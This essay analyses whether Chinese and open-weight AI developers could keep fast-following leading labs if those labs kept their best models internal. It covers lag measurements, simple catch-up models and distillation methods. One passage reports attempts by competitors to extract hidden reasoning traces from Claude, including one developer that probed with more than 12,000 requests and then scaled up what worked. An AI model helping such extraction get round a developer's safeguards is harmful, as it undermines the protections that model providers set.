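# Whether fast following in AI would survive if leading developers kept their best models internal

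## Fast following and the argument that withholding could end it

Fast following in artificial intelligence means matching a leading developer's capability soon afterwards and at lower cost, partly by learning from what that developer has done. The standard example is DeepSeek-R1, which followed OpenAI's o1-preview. Released on 12 September 2024, o1-preview was an early version of the first "reasoning model", which writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1-preview solved 44.6% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics examination for strong American school students, compared with 9.3% for the company's earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI showed users a summary of the steps but hid the raw text, known as the reasoning trace, and listed competitive advantage among its reasons.

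The hiding delayed competitors only briefly. By the end of November 2024, a Chinese company, DeepSeek, had announced a preview model that scored 52.5% to o1-preview's 44.6% (The Diplomat, *Is China Waking up to the Dangers of AI?*, 2024). It released the finished model, R1, on 20 January 2025, four months after o1-preview. DeepSeek (2025) called R1's performance "on par with OpenAI-o1" and put the whole model online for anyone to copy, alter or sell. By the company's own figures, in its technical paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, against 79.2% for the December 2024 version of o1, and 71.5% against 75.7% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimated that R1 took about a tenth as much computation to train as o1, though it described its figure for o1 as a speculative guess.

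R1 caused unusual alarm, but its timing was less unusual. Chinese equivalents tend to arrive four to six months after a new American model, according to *The Imitation Trap*, an August 2026 essay in the newsletter AI Under Heaven. Some now argue that this pattern depends on American companies selling their best models and will end when they stop.

### What counts as following

A leader is a developer at the frontier of capability, and a follower is one that reaches the same level later. The lag is the number of months between the two arrivals. The capability gap is the difference between the two developers at a given moment, measured in points on some capability scale. Following differs from independent invention because the leader's work helps the follower arrive sooner. That help may be a published method, a model the follower can query, or the news that something can be done. Epoch AI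 compares this last kind of help to the four-minute mile, because once one laboratory has made a breakthrough, others know that the effort is worthwhile and invest heavily in it. Economists use the term "spillover" for knowledge that passes between firms without payment.

R1 blurs the line between invention and following. DeepSeek trained it largely by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers, with an algorithm its own researchers had devised. But OpenAI had already announced that reinforcement learning on long reasoning works, and DeepSeek acknowledges in its paper that the web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, though it says it did not include them on purpose. R1 therefore counts as following in the broad sense, even if nobody at DeepSeek set out to copy anything.

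Even if withholding a model stops followers from learning from it, the developer could still lose its lead to theft. Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that are fixed in training and determine its output, has its capability at once. *The Hidden AI Frontier*, a report by Acharya and Delaney for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes unreleased models as what adversaries most want to steal. Keeping a model off the market does not by itself protect it from theft, and may well make it more worth stealing.

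People inside Chinese companies also acknowledge that following has a limit. AI Under Heaven relays a Chinese press account in which Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned his AI division from training on other companies' models. In the press's paraphrase, he reasoned that copying Claude, the American developer Anthropic's model family, would keep narrowing the gap but would hardly ever let ByteDance surpass Claude. Another outlet attributed the ban to fear of the White House. Epoch AI agrees that copying mainly helps with catching up, but adds that a developer that has caught up is better placed to overtake later with its own ideas.

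### Degrees of access

The practice Zhang banned is distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, "teacher" model. Distillation passes on selected skills cheaply, but a Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, notes that it cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do or remove the need for computing power.

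How much a follower can learn this way depends on how widely the leader releases its model. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes release as a gradient. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, run and modify, are at the open end. Full public release of a closed model is next. Anyone may send the model questions through a website or a paid programming interface and collect its answers, but the developer keeps the weights. Under restricted release, only selected outside partners get access. Internal deployment is at the closed end, and *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines it as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it.

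A withheld model is a finished model that the general public cannot use, whether access is limited to the company's staff or extends to partners. When such models exist, the best model the public can use (the public frontier) is less capable than the best model in existence (the true frontier). This gap already exists. Acharya and Delaney point out that when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it also had a model with gold-medal skill in competition mathematics that it did not plan to release for months.

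### The argument in four premises

Parker Whitfill made the core argument in a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, responding to a claim by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI systems that build better AI systems could entrench America's lead over China. In Whitfill's example, OpenAI uses GPT-6 to train GPT-7 and GPT-7 to train GPT-8. A fast follower could then use GPT-8 to train GPT-9 and take the lead after spending far less. He expected leaders to avoid this by keeping their best models for internal use and selling much weaker models, narrow models, or only the products that the models make.

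1. Followers keep up largely because leaders release their models.
2. Leaders will stop releasing their best ones.
3. The withheld models will speed their owners' research.
4. Followers cannot replace what they lose.

Therefore the lag will grow until following no longer works.

Premise 1 is an empirical claim about the past, and there is a good deal to be said for it. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, describes a repeating cycle in which a leader deploys an advance at scale, and other laboratories then identify it, reverse-engineer it and close the gap. Early followers had even more direct help. In late 2023 a Chinese start-up only eight months old, 01.AI, topped a ranking of open models with a system that drew on LLaMA, the open-weight model of the American company Meta, as The Straits Times' *China's rush to dominate AI comes with a twist* reported. (Its founder replied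 that the company had trained the model from scratch on its own data.)

Fast following may depend less on released models than the argument assumes. Epoch AI lists three ways for a laboratory with little computing power to keep up: inventing better methods, replicating the leader's methods, and training on the leader's outputs. Only the third strictly requires access to the leader's model, since methods also spread through gossip and researchers who change jobs. Epoch AI also thinks computing power matters more than any of the three. Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on it in 2025 as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that the capability gap between the United States and China has held roughly steady because the compute gap has.

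Premise 2 is a forecast about what companies will choose to do. Stix and colleagues give two motives for withholding. A model that can do the work of AI researchers, a developer's scarcest labour, may earn more inside the company than outside it. A developer that thinks the first to reach human-level AI will take the whole market also has reason to keep rivals from using its best systems. AI researchers seem to expect withholding more than public deployment, though the sample is small. Of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question in the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half expected companies to keep research-capable models internal and 20% expected public deployment.

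Developers, however, have a financial reason to release their best models. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), observed that developers recoup a significant part of a model's enormous training cost in the few months after its broad release, before competitors arrive and margins shrink. Each week of delay shortens that period. One of the interviewed researchers said a developer could instead train a large model, never release it, and sell cheaper models distilled from it. Followers could still learn from the distilled models, but how far they fell behind would depend on how much weaker those models were than the original.

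Premise 3 is also a forecast, though there is a little evidence for it. Developers already use their models to write code and run experiments, and one can try to measure the research uplift, the factor by which this speeds up their research. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that the gains were perhaps noticeable but not yet transformative, and that this would probably change within a few years. Stix and colleagues imagine a company going from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions. Most of the dispute is about how far uplift will grow toward that level.

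The claim that followers cannot replace what they lose (premise 4) is a forecast, and some early evidence bears on it. In November 2026 *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, cited unnamed sources who said that American safeguards against distillation had slowed Moonshot and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI). Losing access to outputs evidently hurts followers, but the harm may not be permanent, because computing power is being used more efficiently. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) examines what happens as a given amount of computing power yields better models. More developers can then afford any fixed level of capability, while leaders also get more from what they spend. If leaders run into a ceiling on performance, smaller developers close in on them. A follower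 that copies nothing may therefore still reach today's frontier eventually, but this would not refute the argument if it got there too late to matter.

### Why the conclusion needs all four

A recent formal model makes the dependence easier to see. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on agreements between states to restrain AI, the follower starts six months behind and its progress has two parts:

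follower's rate of progress = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The second part is diffusion, and δ (delta) sets how quickly the leader's knowledge reaches the follower. A wider gap gives the follower more to learn, so diffusion adds more to its progress. The follower's own research also speeds up as its models improve, just as the leader's does.

Suppose, in a simplified version of the paper's model with invented numbers, that the leader advances by 1 point a month and the follower's own research adds half a point. If δ is 0.1, the follower also gains a tenth of the gap each month. The gap settles at 5 points, where both advance at the same pace, and the lag is five months. If AI assistance doubles the leader's speed while knowledge keeps flowing as before, the gap triples to 15 points, but the lag rises only to seven and a half months, and it would stay below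 ten months however fast the leader became. Faster research alone therefore does not end following. For that, diffusion has to stop, which requires that releases were its main channel, that leaders close that channel, and that followers find no substitute.

If δ is zero, the lag grows without limit. It lengthens by half a month every month at the old speeds, and by three quarters of a month at the leader's doubled speed. The lag would therefore still grow, though more slowly, even if withheld models did nothing for research. But the leader would then be giving up sales for little in return, which would remove the main reason to expect it to keep withholding.

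### Why states care about the lag

If a rival can always catch up within months, a lead is worth less, and countries should be less afraid of falling behind. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* uses this reasoning to dispute the idea that the first country to build human-level AI would gain a decisive and lasting advantage. It argues that AI development has no finish line and that competitors will replicate whatever the leader builds, noting that America's nuclear monopoly lasted four years. An end to fast following would remove that reassurance. Anthropic's paper on two possible outcomes of US–China competition by 2028 already calls a large lead "enormously advantageous" and urges Washington to lock one in, partly by disrupting distillation. *Agreements Have a Clock* argues that fear is useful in one way, because each side's worry about an unrestrained rival is what makes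 a mutual agreement worth having.

The opposing view is that catching up fuels the race. One investor told The Straits Times that the release of ChatGPT was a "Sputnik moment" that China felt it had to answer, and an AI Under Heaven source thought that without it DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars. A pursuer a few months behind also gives the leader no room to pause. Anthropic's paper is urgent because Anthropic expects the chance of a secure lead to pass. Governments have behaved accordingly. As Chinese models drew closer, the US Treasury Secretary threatened sanctions over distillation in July 2026, and Washington tightened access to chips again in November. Beijing took a fairly hands-off approach while it thought itself far behind, and The Diplomat suggested in 2024 that a Chinese model in first place could change that. If this view is right, a longer lag might calm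 both sides. The nuclear precedent fits it at least as well as it fits Asia Society's view, since the long build-up of Soviet and American arsenals came after the American monopoly had ended.

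## What it would mean for fast following to end

A longer lag could calm governments or alarm them, depending partly on its length. Researchers disagree about how long the lag is now, with estimates for 2026 ranging from about two months to about seven. Most of these estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, which is a fair proxy for comparing followers with leaders because the strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese and the strongest closed ones American.

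### How far behind followers are now

The broadest figures come from Epoch AI, whose Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks (standardised tests) into one score per model. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the overall frontier by an average of three months, or about 7 ECI points, since January 2023. When it repeated the analysis for January to May 2026, the gap was four months, or 8 points.

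For each day of the 2026 period, its researchers took the highest-scoring open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the best model in the world had not been significantly better. To allow for noise, they recalculated the scores many times from resampled benchmark results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations. This test is generous because a model can pass it while probably still being weaker. If the researchers had required the open-weight model to have the higher estimated score, the average lag would have been six months.

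The 8-point gap fits the stricter answer better. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has advanced 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points take about seven months. The choice of test changes the estimated lag by two months, twice the apparent rise from three months to four, so that rise is weak evidence that followers were losing ground.

In cyber security, the lag seems to depend on how long the task is. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. On 70 short tasks that each require a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. On simulated computer networks, where a model must plan and carry out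 a whole attack alone, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months before it. In one 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled.

AISI gives the longer figure less weight because it has few such networks, and it cannot tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. Either way, the lag had shortened from the six to ten months that AISI measured through most of 2025. AISI warns against drawing conclusions beyond cyber. Its American counterpart, CAISI, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, but judged it "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models".

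In October 2026 Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, scored where closed models had stood six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's Cyber ECI, which covers only cyber capability. The result is not a sudden widening of the general four-month lag, though readers could easily take it for one because Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* presented it as a gap "in intelligence" between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. It is not clearly a widening in cyber either, since AISI and Epoch AI use different tests.

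The lag differs for other skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, puts open-weight models about seven months behind at reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Mozilla, which makes Firefox and advocates open models, estimated a lag of about 4.4 months from data on how long a task models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. By Mozilla's calculation, that length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, which would mean the lag was shrinking.

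The measured lag also depends on the day it is measured. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from the first public closed model to each open-weight release that it matched or beat on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a common scale for models of different dates. The lag is 130 days for DeepSeek-R1, the same as the interval since o1-preview, and 95 days for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. The lag is therefore shortest on release day, whereas Epoch AI's daily average includes the waits between releases.

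A lag in months also leaves out how far the leader's current model outperforms the follower's. In late November 2026, as Tom's Hardware reported, Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with 65 points, while K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, had 47. That 18-point gap is compatible with Raschka's 93-day lag, which is counted from the date a closed model first reached K3.1 Pro's score. Anthropic could not change that date by releasing a much better model, and the new score will affect the lag only when a follower reaches it.

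Part of the 18-point gap also comes from the index itself, because Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests and Chinese models did worse on some of the new ones. On earlier versions, the best open-weight model was 9 points behind in June, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), and 3 points behind in Mozilla's September report. Scoring every model on one fixed set of tests does not solve the problem. SemiAnalysis calls this approach a mistake because each benchmark suits the models of its own era, and yaroslavvb concedes that models from 2023 score so low on current tests that their order is mostly noise.

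Most of these figures probably understate the gap. Developers can tune their models to well-known public tests, and Epoch AI thinks it plausible that open-weight developers do so more aggressively. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public with private benchmarks and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Private tests may overstate it, however, because testers who want to keep their questions secret may run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose copies sometimes perform worse than the original.

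### The frontier that outsiders cannot test

All the estimates above count the leader as reaching a capability only when it releases a model. Epoch AI can score only models with enough public test results, and it warns that leading developers do not always release their most capable ones. Raschka adds that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. In *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, the newsletter writer thezvi thought one could argue for a lag of four to seven months, but only by counting from public release and ignoring the Mythos class, a more powerful group of Anthropic models.

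The correction is simple in principle. For any given level of capability,

true lag = public lag + holding time

where the holding time is how long the leader had a model at that level before releasing one. If a leader finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and a follower matches it in October, the public lag is six months and the true lag nine.

Restricted release adds another possible starting date for measuring the lag. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected defenders of important software. In late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that similarly capable models had arrived five months after the Mythos announcement. The true lag would also include the time Anthropic had the model before announcing it. The case doesn't prove that Z.ai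 could follow a model it had no access to, because GPT-5.5, which AISI groups with Mythos Preview for the size of its advance in cyber capability, went on general sale, also in April.

### A simple model of catching up

Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps, two American economists, proposed in 1966 that the technology people actually use improves faster the further it lies behind the best available, and faster still where the workforce is better educated. The diffusion formula in *Agreements Have a Clock* belongs to the same tradition. That formula, however, lets the follower learn from everything the leader can do. To study withholding, one should let it learn only from what the leader has released:

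follower's yearly progress = a + k(P − F)

F is the follower's level and P is the public frontier, both in ECI points. The number of points the follower gains per year from its own research is a. The strength of spillover is k, like δ in the earlier formula but per year instead of per month.

If the public frontier advances by g points a year, the gap settles, as before, where the follower advances at the same pace:

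gap = (g − a) / k

Dividing the gap by g turns it into a lag in years.

This example uses g = 15, close to the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured. The values a = 9 and k = 0.8 are only illustrative, chosen to give a realistic result. The gap settles at (15 − 9) / 0.8 = 7.5 points. At 15 points a year, that is a lag of six months, the same as Epoch AI's stricter estimate.

If the spillover halves, to k = 0.4, the gap eventually settles at 15 points and the lag at twelve months, though this takes years. With no spillover, the gap keeps growing. The follower's own research adds 9 points a year while the frontier advances 15, so a follower that starts six months behind loses another 6 points, or 4.8 months, every year.

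| Spillover (k) | Lag after 3 months | After 1 year | After 2 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (unchanged) | 6.0 months | 6.0 months | 6.0 months | 6 months |
| 0.4 (halved) | 6.6 months | 8.0 months | 9.3 months | 12 months |
| 0 (none) | 7.2 months | 10.8 months | 15.6 months | grows without limit |

Three months after the change, the lag would differ by about two and a half weeks depending on whether the spillover had halved or ended. Epoch AI's two tests for having caught up give lags that differ by two months. Lag measurements from late 2026 could therefore hardly distinguish a setback for fast following from its end, even if nothing else had changed.

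### Three meanings of "end"

The mildest outcome that people might call an end to fast following is a longer but stable lag. Weaker spillover produces this, as in the middle row of the table, and so does a fixed delay before release. If leaders hold back every model for six months, the public frontier still advances by 15 points a year, but half a year late. The follower stays six months behind the public frontier, which puts it twelve months behind the true one, but it still reaches every level that the leader reaches.

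A year might still matter a great deal. AISI regards the lag as time for defenders with access to the strongest closed models to prepare before comparable capabilities become available without the same safeguards. Doubling the lag would be a real gain for those defenders, but a government hoping for a permanent lead would still lose it, only later.

A more serious outcome is a lag that keeps growing. The follower still reaches each level eventually, but with a longer delay each time. This happens if spillover stops, or if it continues but the models on sale improve more slowly than the ones leaders keep internal. Whitfill expects roughly the second case. Suppose the true frontier advances by 15 points a year and the public frontier by only 10. The follower then settles 1.25 points, or about six weeks, behind the best public model, while both fall another 5 points behind the true frontier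 every year.

If leaders kept their best models internal, public measurements of the lag would be badly misleading. Suppose leaders have released every model immediately until now, and release nothing from today. The follower keeps learning from the models already released and catches up with them in just under eight months. Every public index would then show no lag. But the true frontier would be 9.6 points ahead, and the follower, with nothing left to learn from, would start falling a further 6 points behind each year. A shrinking public lag could therefore mean either that followers were doing well or that leaders had recently stopped releasing models.

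In the most extreme outcome, the capability gap grows ever faster. Withholding alone cannot cause this. As long as the leader's speed is constant, the gap can widen by at most g − a, or 6 points a year in the example, even if no knowledge leaks out. For the widening to accelerate, g − a must keep growing, as it would if withheld models kept speeding up their owner's research and the follower's research did not speed up to match. Amodei's claim that self-improving AI could entrench an American lead depends on something like this.

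The conclusion of the four-premise argument is that the lag will grow until following no longer works. Evidence that a restriction has slowed followers down is not enough to support this. One also has to show that the lag would keep growing, rather than level off once the gap was wide enough for the remaining spillover to offset the restriction.

### What the model leaves out

Through gossip and job changes, followers can learn from the true frontier, including models that leaders have not released. A second spillover term, proportional to the follower's distance from the true frontier, can represent these leaks. If leaders released nothing and the leaks had a strength of 0.2, the gap would settle at 30 points and the lag at two years. Following would be very slow, but the lag would not grow without limit.

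The model also has a single leading developer, while in reality there are several. P is the best AI model that anyone has released, so if one company withholds its best model, that makes little difference while a rival keeps selling one that is nearly as good. For fast following to end, the leaders would have to withhold their best models together, or the one withholding would have to be well ahead of the rest.

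Followers learn in steps, not continuously as the formula assumes. Epoch AI notes that even a follower that understood a new model's methods on the day of its release would need a fresh training run, which might take three months, while the leader moved on. This sets a minimum lag for anything a follower must train from scratch. It also makes progress uneven, as in the 29 days that K3.1 Pro lost after its release. Epoch AI adds that leaders also learn from followers, by reading their papers, and can study their open-weight models. If followers became secretive in return, g might fall too.

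Both a and k depend on the follower's computing power, since it needs chips to run its own experiments and to train on what it learns. This makes the events of autumn 2026 harder to interpret, because Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese developers faced tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation at the same time. In the example, if the follower lost a third of its own progress, a would fall from 9 to 6 and the follower would settle nine months behind, even with k unchanged. An observer who saw only the longer lag might well attribute it to the loss of distillation rather than to the chip controls.

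Even in steady conditions, we cannot tell from the lag how much a follower depends on releases. While releases continue, a follower with a = 3 and k = 1.6 settles six months behind a frontier that moves 15 points a year, and so does one with a = 13.5 and k = 0.2. If all spillover stopped, the first would be 15.6 months behind a year later, and the second only 7.2 months.

Choosing between such cases requires evidence about the channels themselves. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that also publishes on AI, relays an estimate that Chinese models are six and a half months behind the best American ones, that they would be about 13 months behind based on computing power alone, and that distillation accounts for the difference. If that is right, followers owe a large part of their position to a channel that leaders can try to close. But the estimate doesn't show how fast followers would fall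 further behind without distillation, so it supports a longer lag more than a growing one.

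## What followers gain by distilling released models

If the estimate reported by 80,000 Hours is right, distillation halves the lag between Chinese and American models. How much a follower gains depends on whether it collects the stronger model's answers, its reasoning, or its evaluations of the weaker model's outputs.

### Training on answers

The simplest kind of distillation begins with a set of questions. The follower sends them to the teacher, stores the replies, throws away the bad ones and trains its own model on the rest. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the student's parameters so that it gives higher probabilities to the tokens the teacher actually wrote. For a question x and a teacher's reply made up of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, training tries to minimise

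loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

where p is the probability the student gives to each token, considering the question and the tokens before it. The loss would be zero if the student were certain to write exactly what the teacher wrote, and it rises the less likely the student was to write it.

Epoch AI considers "distillation" an inaccurate name for training on a closed model's replies. In the original technique, the student model is also trained on the probabilities that the teacher model assigned to tokens it did not output. Customers of a closed model usually get only the text, so a follower gains less from each reply than a leader does when it distils its own model into a cheaper one.

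Training on another model's answers mainly passes on skills close to the questions asked. Reuters found many examples of such training in a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, published in Khaleej Times as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one example from April 2025, Alibaba researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, refined and scored it, and trained smaller versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on it. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was being able to pay for an expensive query once, store the good answer and reuse it.

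The model a follower distills does not have to be new. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan described training a smaller model on plans that GPT-4o wrote for teams of AI agents working on programming problems. GPT-4o was by then almost two years old. For a narrow skill like writing these plans, a follower may lose little if leaders withhold their latest models.

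### Training on reasoning traces

A student model often learns little from the final answer to a hard problem. Every answer on the AIME, for example, is a whole number from 0 to 999, and a student trained only on that number learns almost nothing about how to find it. A reasoning trace may run to thousands of tokens and includes the choice of method, the intermediate results, and the mistakes the teacher corrected. The training procedure is the same as before, but the student now learns to write out the working before the answer. In mathematics, the follower can also check the final answers automatically and discard traces with wrong ones.

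Leaders hide or summarise their traces partly for this reason. Anthropic now has Claude summarise its reasoning, which makes the transcripts less useful for training another model, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Followers seem to value the full text. Anthropic accuses Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai of trying to recover it, and says that another developer, which it does not name, sent more than 12,000 requests to test ways of doing so. Most failed, but the developer then scaled up the methods that worked.

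Developers can benefit from distilling a model even when its reasoning traces are hidden. OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning from the start, but by November 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University had selected about 5,000 of its answers and translated them with GPT-4o mini. They assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters. In their paper, they also reported that a model trained on o1's outputs beat o1-preview on the AIME. They warned that relying on distillation could leave developers dependent on breakthroughs by those with more advanced models.

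### Using the stronger model as a grader

A follower can also use the stronger model to grade its own model's work. This is useful in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts a task many times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. A program can check whether a sum is right or code passes its tests, but it can't easily judge a legal memo or a research summary. A stronger model can score these against a list of criteria, and the score serves as the reward.

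Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek of using Claude in this way. In September the company added that Z.ai had used Claude to judge its models' outputs, filter its training data, and write new tasks along with solutions and tests. This gives the follower a standard for good work, and often a supply of training tasks, but its model has to work out how to meet that standard itself. It might therefore find solutions that the teacher model would not have written, provided the teacher can recognise them as good.

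In correction, which falls between grading and imitation, the follower has the stronger model improve a draft, then trains the student model on the improved version. According to Anthropic, Xiaomi replayed its own users' conversations and coding sessions through Claude to produce better training data, and also used Claude to tidy long conversations and judge the quality of some answers.

### Why reinforcement learning is still needed

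Imitation prepares a student model badly for its own mistakes, because the teacher's examples mostly show situations the teacher got into, and a weaker model will eventually get into others. This may not matter much on a short problem. But a student that takes the right step 99% of the time, and cannot recover from a wrong one, will finish a 100-step task only about 37% of the time. Reinforcement learning lets the student practise handling the situations its own choices produce, including recovering from errors.

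Epoch AI, drawing on the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, doubts that distillation can fully explain how models learn to reason across many kinds of task. Developers usually also need large-scale reinforcement learning, which requires computing power and a large collection of environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises. A follower that distils first can start this training with a better model, which will succeed more often and so have more successes to learn from.

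GLM-5.2 came closer to the frontier on AISI's short exercises than on its simulated networks. AISI could not identify the cause, but it may be that imitation carries over better to short tasks than to long ones.

### What the experiments found

Early research made imitation look much less promising. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's replies. Human raters thought the models' replies were about as good as ChatGPT's, but targeted tests showed little improvement on tasks that the training data did not cover well. The models had picked up ChatGPT's fluent, confident style without its accuracy. The researchers concluded that developers would do better to improve their base models, the models they start with before this extra training.

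Base models have since improved a great deal, and reasoning traces have given students more than a style to copy. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues took a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that scored 26.7% on the AIME and raised its score to 50% by training it on just 1,000 questions with traces from a Google model. A thousand examples can't teach a model much mathematics, so the student probably already knew most of what it needed and learned from the traces how to use it. Distillation now works well largely because students start with more knowledge, which is consistent with the 2023 advice about base models.

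DeepSeek carried out a much larger experiment when it released R1. It generated about 800,000 training examples, most of them reasoning traces, and trained several smaller models on them without any further reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's compilation gives these scores for the Qwen versions:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
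| Qwen student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student has 32 billion parameters, almost as many as its teacher, R1, uses for each token (its active parameters). But R1 has 671 billion parameters in total, about 21 times as many as the student. The student scored within 3 points of R1 on MATH, a set of competition problems easier than the AIME, and within about 7 points on the AIME. It trailed R1 by more than 9 points on GPQA, where knowledge matters more.

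The smallest student shows how uneven the transfer can be. It scored 28.9% on the AIME, three times GPT-4o's score, though GPT-4o is surely a far larger model. But it scored only 33.8% on GPQA, a multiple-choice test with four options, where guessing would earn 25%. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student could be a hundred times smaller than its teacher and keep the same broad set of abilities. It also warns that developers may have optimised distilled models for particular benchmarks, and notes that OpenAI's "mini" models often do worse on tasks that require recalling a lot of knowledge.

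DeepSeek then tested whether a small model could do as well without learning from R1. It trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning instead. That model scored 47% on the AIME and 55% on GPQA, while the version distilled from R1 scored 72.6% and 62.1%. At this size, distillation worked much better than reinforcement learning. However, R1's own ability came from large-scale reinforcement learning on a much larger base model, and DeepSeek concluded that going beyond current limits would probably take an even larger base model and more reinforcement learning.

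Followers are unusually well placed to benefit from distillation because another developer has already paid for the teacher model. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues at Apple, 2025) measured how a student model's performance depends on its size, its training data and its teacher. A developer that must also train the teacher, and wants only one student, usually uses its computing power better with ordinary training. If the teacher already exists, distillation works better until the amount of training reaches a threshold, which rises with the student's size, and ordinary training catches up. The paper also found that too strong a teacher can make the student worse. Its students learned from the teacher's full probabilities, which followers cannot normally see, so the results are only a rough guide to what followers gain from distilling on text.

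### How much computing power it saves

These experiments measure test scores, but a follower short of chips wants to know how much computing power distillation can save. Epoch AI tried to estimate the savings in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, using Qwen models distilled from R1. By its estimate, distillation let these models reach a given GPQA score with several times less pre-training compute, and a given MATH score with at least hundreds of times less. Epoch AI doubts the size of the MATH figure because the estimates from the two tests differ so widely.

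Epoch AI therefore looked for savings across a wider range of tasks. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included some distillation, beat the best open models of its size with six times fewer training tokens. Other improvements contributed to that result, so Epoch AI treats a sixfold saving as the upper limit of what distillation achieved. OpenAI's mini models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they come from, but people comparing replies preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. Neither a saving in tokens nor a saving in parameters converts directly into a saving in compute. From this patchy evidence, Epoch AI guessed in April 2026 that distillation could bring a follower very close to broad frontier ability with several times less compute, but probably not with ten times less.

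Many Chinese and open-weight developers have about a tenth of the leader's computing power. Suppose that distillation cut the computing power they need by a factor of four, a number chosen only for illustration. They could then do what would otherwise take four tenths of the leader's computing power, so their effective shortage would fall from tenfold to two-and-a-half-fold. A follower that wanted only one narrow skill could save far more.

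White House science adviser Michael Kratsios described similar limits in an April 2026 memorandum. He wrote that foreign distillers could not replicate the full capabilities of American models but could sell similar ones at a lower price, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

Anthropic says that in its own experiments, distillation significantly improved the student model with fewer exchanges than Chinese developers had collected. It also says the student got better at dangerous tasks in biology and cyber security even when the exchanges contained little about either. The second result conflicts with the 2023 finding that imitation hardly helps outside the subjects it covers. Anthropic's claim is plausible if traces teach general habits of reasoning, but the company gave no figures and has a commercial interest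 in stronger action against its competitors.

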